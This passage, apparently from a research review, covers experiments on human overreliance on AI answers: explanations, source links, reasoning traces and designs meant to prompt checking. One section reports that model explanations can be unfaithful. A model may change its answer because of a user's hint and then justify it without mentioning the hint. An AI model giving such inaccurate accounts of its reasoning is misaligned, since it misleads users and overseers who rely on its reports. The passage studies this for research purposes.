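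The researchers got the explanations by telling ChatGPT that an answer was correct, whether or not it was, and asking why. The links came from the search engine Perplexity, and all led to real, relevant pages.

| What came with Theta's answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% |

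Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which few remedies have done. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in overreliance.

These rates probably include many mistakes that people would have made without Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and when Theta gave no explanation or links, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones (78.2% compared with 67.2%). The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

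Which version is best depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the experiment stayed the same, people's accuracy would be:

| What came with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With the more accurate AI, explanations raise accuracy only because people follow more of its advice.

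People's ratings suggest why explanations didn't help them catch the errors. When there were no links, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer if it came with an explanation (27.6%) than if it had neither an explanation nor links (65.3%).

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance and occurred on only three questions, so people may have accepted fewer wrong answers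 there just because those questions were easier.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This seems worth testing, but it would miss every error that the model explains consistently. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will also have fewer such clues to the remaining errors.

### Reasoning traces and arguments for both sides

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reading the trace helps people catch errors. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them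 wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

The share of wrong answers accepted in the table below can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
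| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the trace made as many correct judgements as those who read two-sided arguments. Reading the trace led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. These results don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's conclusion, which is that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

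The conclusion also depends on an unusual measure. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that traces and explanations increased false trust, but it was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw only the answer.

Two-sided arguments produced the lowest overreliance, as in Si and colleagues' study. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

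### An experiment in which explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report a much better result. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the advice was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the model's answer, they accepted it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. When they also saw the model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

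One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, while checking a claim about Brazil's population requires outside knowledge. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people less accurate on LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. Cohen and colleagues got a conflicting result when they showed the same explanations to another group, which found the right answer in 36.2% of such cases, more than with the AI's answer alone.

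The new result comes from 20 people per group, who each saw four wrong answers. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which suggests that at least one is a misprint. The gain in overall accuracy is large, but the evidence that explanations helped people catch errors is less certain.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right answer 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate among the four groups with AI advice, although the differences weren't significant. In a separate test with 27 people, accuracy on such puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. Seeing the explanation as well raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

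### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a user adds "I think it's B" to a question, and this makes the model switch from A to B. If the model defends B with facts about the subject and never mentions the user's opinion, its explanation isn't faithful, even if every fact is true. Researchers can test for this by adding such a hint and checking whether the explanation mentions it, but someone who sees only one answer can't tell whether its explanation is faithful.

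Palod and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning traces don't faithfully record a model's computations, and that a model can reach the right answer even when its trace doesn't make sense to a reader. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the trace.

Many users assume that a model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they show how it reached its answers. Nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues observed thought this was at least roughly true of ChatGPT's explanations, especially when it listed steps or sources. People are also poor at spotting unfaithful explanations. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, described by Palod and colleagues, people who saw explanations in isolation trusted unfaithful ones as much as faithful ones.

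A faithful explanation may still not help people catch an error. If a model remembers the wrong dose of a drug and reasons correctly from it, a faithful explanation will contain the wrong dose and a sound argument. The explanation may also be too long to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found reasoning traces long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. Readers may not look for flaws if they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

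An explanation is more useful for catching errors if people can check it than if it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. A mathematical proof is useful even if the model wrote it after choosing the answer, because a reader can test each step. Faithfulness matters more to someone studying how the model works, for example to find out whether a patient's race influences the model's medical advice.

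### Links that few people open

Links let readers check an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants in the Theta experiment never opened one. Participants opened at least one link for only 25.8% of the answers that had any. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, participants checked sources 63.8% of the time. The lower figure is probably closer to what people do at home, although someone with a real question may care more about the answer than a paid participant does.

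When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were none. This may be partly because the people who opened links were more careful anyway. They were still wrong in nearly two thirds of these cases, although the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. They also spent about twice as long on each question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08), which probably explains why so few people opened links.

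Real chatbots don't always provide sources this good. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. Bad links may be worse than no links, because some participants found an answer more credible just for having them. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, source icons also slightly raised people's initial trust.

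An answer can also sound well sourced without giving any sources. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 answers from real conversations with chatbots. Their software found appeals to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. In a small manual check, about a third of the apparent appeals were false alarms, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Some saved conversations may also have lost links that users originally saw, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

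### Tying each claim to its evidence

Even a good link may lead to a 15-page paper in which only one sentence matters. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that makes this sentence easier to find. A language model first splits a set of scientific papers into separate claims, and the software finds the supporting text for each one. When a chatbot answers a question about the papers, the language model splits the answer into claims too and matches them with those in the papers. Users can then see which parts of the answer the papers support and which relevant findings the answer left out.

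The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage for each sentence.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
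| Reliance on its draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail but kept just as much of its text. They also found the interface significantly harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people may have had too little time to act on their doubts while learning a new tool.

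This doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help people catch errors, because the study didn't count errors. It measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The formula leaves out common words such as "the". If someone replaces 50 of a draft's 200 remaining words, reliance is 0.75, whether those edits corrected serious mistakes or only improved the style. Someone who corrects the one wrong number in an otherwise accurate draft will score close to 1, although the interface should help people make that kind of correction. An experiment with planted errors, like the one by Liu and colleagues, would be a better test.

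PaperTrail also had technical problems. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, including some who couldn't use the system properly because of delays. In tests on two existing collections, the software found 62% and 88% of the claims that others had listed, so it may sometimes report that an answer left out a claim when the answer included it.

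### How often do people check in real conversations?

People in experiments know that researchers will study their answers, so their behaviour may not show how often people check a chatbot in everyday use. Biswas and Lin therefore studied how users replied when a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. The conversations dated from 2023 to 2025, and users had either shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them. A language model classified each reply as checking (such as "What is your source?"), challenging (such as disputing a date) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

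Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of their replies. They may have checked more often than that, because the records don't show whether they opened a link or looked something up elsewhere. But the figure leaves out answers that users never replied to, including the last one in each conversation, and users may often have simply accepted those. One person reviewed samples of the replies that software had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the software missed.

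Much of the checking took place in a few conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least 70.6% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%). People who run faulty code soon see that it doesn't work, but they may take much longer to notice an error in a draft.

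Users were only slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation when the chatbot had sounded unsure, after controlling for topic, model and length. They were also asking the same chatbot that had given the answer, and going back to it helped little in the think-aloud study.

### Microsoft's three design goals

In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived three design goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* presents these goals to companies building products that generate text from reliable sources, such as a specialist database. The table compares each goal with experiments on features that could help achieve it.

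| Goal | Examples of features | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a realistic idea of what the AI can do | Introductions, disclaimers | Warnings and feedback about an overconfident AI lowered overreliance but raised underreliance |
| Signal when to verify | Uncertainty expressions, cognitive forcing functions | First-person hedges and forcing functions lowered overreliance in some experiments, but red marks on uncertain words made people agree with the AI more |
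| Make verification easier | Sources, explanations | Highlighted paths in hard mazes and links to good sources lowered overreliance, but written explanations often raised it |

The third goal has the best experimental support, because the maze studies directly varied the effort of checking and the Theta experiment compared the same kind of answer with and without links. The evidence for the first goal is the weakest. People can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong, so this knowledge may only make them warier of every answer. None of these experiments tested the three goals together.

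Microsoft warns that many remedies can backfire and advises companies to test them on users. For sources and explanations, it suggests measuring how accurately people complete a task, how long they take and how satisfied they are. Theta's explanations would have done well on these measures when there were no links, because they raised people's overall accuracy and their ratings of the answers and took little extra time. But people also accepted more of the wrong answers. A company would notice this only if it included some answers it knew to be wrong and counted how often people accepted them.

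## Can people be made to think before they accept generated text?

Most people in the Theta experiment never opened any of the links to good sources they were given. Some research teams have therefore tried building interruptions into chatbots and writing tools, like the cognitive forcing functions used with classifiers. Two of the experiments below measured whether people accepted wrong output, and in both, some designs did better than others in some comparisons. The rest measured effort, memory, copying or opinions, which can change without anyone catching an error.

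### From first answers to first drafts

Making people wait for the advice is the only forcing design from the meal experiment that can be used in a chatbot unchanged. A button that reveals the advice on demand adds nothing, since people who type a question into a chatbot have already asked for the answer. Requiring people to give their own answer first is impractical when the answer is a whole report.

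People can still write down a rough position or an outline. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites work by Zhi and colleagues in which people who began a task alone showed stronger critical thinking than those who had a language model from the start, provided they had enough time. Early access could determine which facts and positions people went on to consider. A short outline might prevent some of that, but it won't reveal a wrong date in the finished text.

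Researchers have therefore tried other ways to make people think.

| Design | What the person has to do | Did an experiment measure overreliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer | Work out the conclusion from the AI's reasoning | Yes |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Say what a step assumes, or what would happen if it failed | Yes |
| Own reply first | Draft a short reply before the chatbot responds | No |
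| Guided steps | Answer the chatbot's questions or build the text piece by piece | No |
| Overlap display | See how closely their text resembles the AI's | No |
| Delay | Wait for the response | No |

### Withholding the answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two difficult LSAT reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The study paid them $1.28, plus up to 26 cents for correct answers. The LSAT advice was deliberately wrong half the time, and the advice about the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

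Each person belonged to one of four groups of about 100. The first saw a recommended answer with an explanation. The second saw the same text followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For the third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an explanation that argued for an answer without stating it. In the jar task, for example, the researchers removed the final step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

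The results cover only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Asterisks mark significant differences from plain advice.

| LSAT questions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38%* | 48% |
| Answer left implicit | 37%* | 42% |

Everyone in this experiment answered alone before seeing any advice, yet people who saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong recommendations. So even where answering first takes little effort, people still often over-rely on the advice.

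Highlighting and implicit answers reduced overreliance by 18 and 19 percentage points. They also seem to have made people reject correct advice more often, although those increases were not significant. The reductions are less useful than they look, because Bo and colleagues count any switch to wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. First answers were right only 36% of the time, so many people who resisted a wrong recommendation kept a wrong answer.

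If four in ten of the answers people kept were right, leaving the answer implicit would produce 7.6 more right answers per 100 cases of wrong advice (0.4 × 19) and lose 8 per 100 cases of right advice. It would then improve final accuracy only if the AI was right less than about half the time when it disagreed with the person. For highlighting, the limit is about a third. In the experiment, none of the new designs differed significantly from plain advice in final accuracy.

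The disclaimer was the only design that lowered both kinds of error on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). That is encouraging for something so easy to add, but the paper's main table reports 36 comparisons with plain advice, and about two would reach p < 0.05 by chance alone. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task.

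The jar task shows how withholding an answer can go wrong. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and the advice counted as good if it would have improved their estimate. With plain advice, people followed good advice 80% of the time and bad advice 61% of the time. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, they followed both 45% of the time. The fall in following bad advice was significant. The table gives p = 0.17 for the larger fall in following good advice, which may be a misprint, because a smaller fall under a looser definition has p < 0.001. Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were content with their own guess didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

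Spending more time on the advice did not reliably lead to better decisions. Relative to the time spent on their first answer, people took longest over implicit answers, nearly twice as long as over plain advice in the jar task. Highlighting also slowed them down, while the disclaimer added little time and gave the best result on the LSAT questions. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it less accurate.

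People also could not tell when they had made a wrong decision. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02). A chatbot that asked "Are you sure?" and let confident people continue would therefore have failed to stop many of the wrong decisions.

The highlighting result also conflicts with an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, in which coloured words made people agree with the AI more often. Their participants saw the advice straight away. People who already have their own answer may treat a red word as a reason to keep it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

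### Questions about the AI's plan

A generated report has no single answer to withhold. But many AI systems now show a plan before they carry out a long task, and a person can question the plan without writing the report themselves. They might notice a missing essential step more easily in a list of six steps than in 500 words of fluent prose.

In July and August 2025, researchers tested this with 214 people in Britain and the United States. For each of five writing tasks, participants reviewed a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it, both produced by GPT-4o. The researchers had planted errors in three of the plans, and the drafts based on those plans contained the same errors.

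| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay from a source document | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | An essential step missing |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant steps added |

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. Then they answered the questions assigned to their group:

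- The assumptions group (45 people) chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. They could pick from suggested assumptions or write their own.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most important step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group (59 people) answered both sets of questions.
- The remaining 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

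Finally, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback, with the chance of a bonus for good comments. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone's feedback on a faulty plan or draft did not identify the planted error. This is a strict measure, since a person might notice irrelevant steps and not think them worth mentioning.

Overreliance was lowest in the group that got assumptions questions and highest in the group that got what-if questions. The difference was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons) and, based on the effect size, at most about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. The abstract's claim that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore broader than the results support. The experiment shows that one kind of question worked better than another,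 but not that asking questions worked better than asking none. Some of the difference between the two groups may exist because the what-if questions distracted people from the error.

Even that difference is less certain than the p-value suggests. The test treated each person's three judgements of faulty work as if they came from three different people, which usually makes a result look more precise than it is.

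A regression in the appendix gives the opposite ranking for accuracy, meaning how often people correctly judged whether the work contained an error. The regression accounts for repeated judgements and adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

| Group | Rank in the raw results | Adjusted accuracy as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% |
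| What-if | 4 (least accurate) | 58% |

Taken literally, the regression means that the assumptions questions more than halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with asking no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), which would be a reason not to use them.

More likely, the regression swapped correct and incorrect judgements. The ranking is exactly reversed, and so is the effect of the tasks. People did worse on the tasks with planted errors in the raw results, but better in the regression. In the regression, open-minded thinkers were also less accurate, which would be surprising. At one point the researchers interpret the low figure for the assumptions group as fewer incorrect judgements.

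The appendix defines the outcome as a correct judgement. If the outcome was in fact reversed, adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions questions and 48% without any, which would support the abstract much better than the raw results do. The appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison after correction for multiple tests, but correcting for six comparisons would not normally raise a p-value from 0.002 to 0.33. The regression is too inconsistent to count as evidence for or against the questions.

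Uneven dropout raises a further doubt. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, and their final sizes imply that roughly a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out. If the least patient people left, those who stayed would have looked more careful even if the questions had no effect. However, the group that answered both sets of questions lost hardly anyone, so the assumptions questions don't seem to have driven people away.

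The questions had little measurable downside. Neither overall mental workload nor the rate at which people rejected sound work differed significantly between the groups. The rejection rate was highest among people who got no questions, but it was based on only two tasks, one of them a 45-word library notice.

People's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two sets of questions together as significantly more helpful than either set alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. A company that chose by ratings would have picked the longest version, with no good evidence that it caught more errors. According to the abstract, people found the what-if questions most helpful, but the ratings of the two single sets did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each set, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the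 what-if questions.

The interviews also suggest how the assumptions questions might help. One participant had skimmed the draft of the review analysis and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. Others reopened the source to answer the questions. Readers can easily check an assumption about the source by looking at it again, but they can't look up what would have happened if a step had failed. This difference fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about the effort of checking, and it may explain why two questions that both require thought had different results.

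### Making people do part of the writing

Chen and Gero interrupted the conversation. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power, using a different method each time. The table shows how strongly participants felt that the paragraphs were their own.

| Method | What people had to do | Ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
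| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the response | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft their own reply before the chatbot responded | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the response for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per response | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a response about half as long | 3.92 |
| Elenchus | Answer the chatbot's questions, with no text supplied | 4.25 |
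| No chatbot | Write alone | 4.71 |

All six designs increased the feeling of ownership, and all but User Echo helped people remember significantly more of what they had written. These results from hour-long sessions show that people were more involved in writing the text, but not whether they would have accepted fewer errors, because the researchers planted no errors and the topics were matters of opinion.

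People took about three minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and up to six and a half with the new designs. On average, every one of the new designs also took longer than writing without a chatbot. One participant said of the 15-second limit, "I just wrote it myself". That is a success if the aim is to prevent unnecessary use of AI, but someone who needed information from the chatbot would have gone without it.

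User Echo is the closest of the six to having people answer first. It brought their own ideas into the conversation early and increased frustration least. But after people had written their reply, the chatbot could still supply a complete paragraph that they could use with few changes. Chen and Gero suggest that contributing an idea at the start doesn't ensure that people read the later text carefully. An outline written before a report would have the same weakness.

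Of the six designs, the chatbot that only asked questions did best on ownership and improved recall the most. It avoids wrong text by supplying none, so it is more a replacement for advice than a way to check it. One participant who had already decided what to argue wanted supporting facts but got more questions.

Programming teachers have a stronger reason to accept such drawbacks, because their students need to learn the skill. Chen and Gero describe work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) on techniques that make learners explain, predict or trace AI-written code before they use it. The most effective was "Lead and Reveal", in which learners reason through a problem step by step before they see the full code. The techniques were meant to improve learning, which is a different outcome from rejecting faulty code. Students who can trace each line should be better able to find a bug, but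 to measure overreliance, researchers would have to plant one and count how many students submitted it.

Another approach is to show people how much they have taken from the AI, without changing the writing process. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story by O. Henry. The AI gave a complete answer for an analytical question, and a list of key points and a suggested structure for a creative one. People who saw the complete answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and tone. This may be due to the form of help or the kind of task, since each task came with only one form of help.

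Welzel and Vincent call this "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance. They had checked the AI's suggestions for accuracy, so copying them introduced no factual errors. They then built an editor that shows people how similar their text is to the AI's suggestions as they write, and four students tried it while thinking aloud. The display seems to have made the students more aware of what they were reusing. That awareness may not change what people accept, and a similarity score can't help them much in deciding, because it rises equally whether the sentence they copy is true or false.

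### A delay can make an answer look better

A pause would be the easiest forcing function to add to a chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word. Half the participants created something, such as a slogan, and the other half worked on advice, such as what to tell a friend who wants to become an artist.

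The researchers logged how often people sent and edited prompts or copied and pasted text, and found that this depended on the task, with no clear effect from the length of the wait. But people who waited two seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took a long wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although some became frustrated or began to doubt that it was working properly.

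Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers. But if a delay makes an answer seem more carefully considered, it could increase the overreliance that forcing functions are meant to reduce. They cite a similar finding by Lee and colleagues that people sometimes rated the same AI-generated image more highly when it had taken longer to appear.

During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, people had a photograph to study and lists to choose from, whereas someone waiting for a chatbot to write a slogan has nothing to check yet. A pause after the text appears, before the person can copy or send it, would give them time to check it, but none of these experiments tried one. Chatbots that reason at length before answering already make people wait 20 seconds or more, so many users now experience the delay that might make an answer look better.

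### Getting used to it and getting around it

People may come to ignore a chatbot's disclaimer, just as they ignore repeated security warnings. Bo and colleagues therefore expect a fixed warning to work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They also suggest showing the warning only when errors are especially likely.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how quickly the effects fade. Half of the participants in the disclaimer experiment finished within ten minutes, and those assigned the disclaimer saw it four times. Chen and Gero's participants used each design for one paragraph. The plan experiment tested a single design for the longest time, with five tasks in about an hour. Its logs show that people in the assumptions group answered questions about several steps on average, although only one was compulsory. They were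 evidently still engaged, but they were also competing for a bonus.

Questions about a plan might lose their effect more slowly than a disclaimer, because they change with every plan. A person can learn to skip a disclaimer that is always the same, but needs to read a new question to answer it. However, the questions about assumptions had no wrong answers, so someone in a hurry could pick any option and move on.

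Some people get around an obstacle before they have had time to get used to it. When Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant added strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Both met the requirement without adding any thought. Software can block these tricks, but it can't stop people from opening another chatbot. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their original 54 participants who appeared to have pasted in text from outside tools, which the instructions had forbidden. If a company makes its own assistant slower to use, its employees may switch to a faster one.

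People might keep using a tool that interrupts them if they chose the interruption themselves. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which guides users through a problem step by step when they turn it on. Many of their participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. But people who accept answers too easily may be the least likely to turn such a mode on. In the interviews about plans, two of the 12 people preferred no questions in their everyday tools and considered themselves already critical of AI output. They may have been right, but someone who overlooks errors would probably give the same reason.

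### Interrupting people only when it matters

Interrupting people when the AI's work is sound wastes their time. Suppose 10 of an AI's 100 drafts contain a serious error, and that asking people questions about the plan takes two minutes per draft and raises their chance of catching an error from 40% to 60%. These numbers are invented, since no experiment has measured them. Asking the questions about every draft would take 200 minutes and catch two more errors, or 100 minutes per additional error.

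If software could pick out 20 drafts that include 7 of the 10 faulty ones, asking only about those would take 40 minutes and catch 1.4 more errors, or about 29 minutes per error. Twenty drafts chosen at random would contain two faulty ones on average, which brings the time back to 100 minutes per error, so asking about fewer drafts saves time per error only if the software picks faulty ones more often than chance would.

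The other 80 drafts still contain three errors, and people may check them less carefully if they take the absence of questions to mean that a draft is safe. If their chance of catching those errors falls from 40% to 20%, they miss 0.6 more errors, and the net gain shrinks from 1.4 errors to 0.8. If they stop checking those drafts, the gain shrinks to 0.2. A test of selective interruptions should therefore also count the errors that people miss when they aren't interrupted.

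No experiment described here tested selective questions about longer texts. The closest is the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment, which marked only words the model was uncertain about but may have made people doubt the whole text. Better uncertainty estimates might improve the targeting, but a system that interrupts people only when the model is uncertain will not alert them to errors the model makes with high confidence.

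Designers can also choose when to interrupt users based on how much harm an error would do. A hospital might ask a doctor a question before she copies a dose into a prescription, but let her request a meeting summary without interruption. This approach doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors, but someone must decide in advance which mistakes matter most and keep the list short enough that the question remains unusual.
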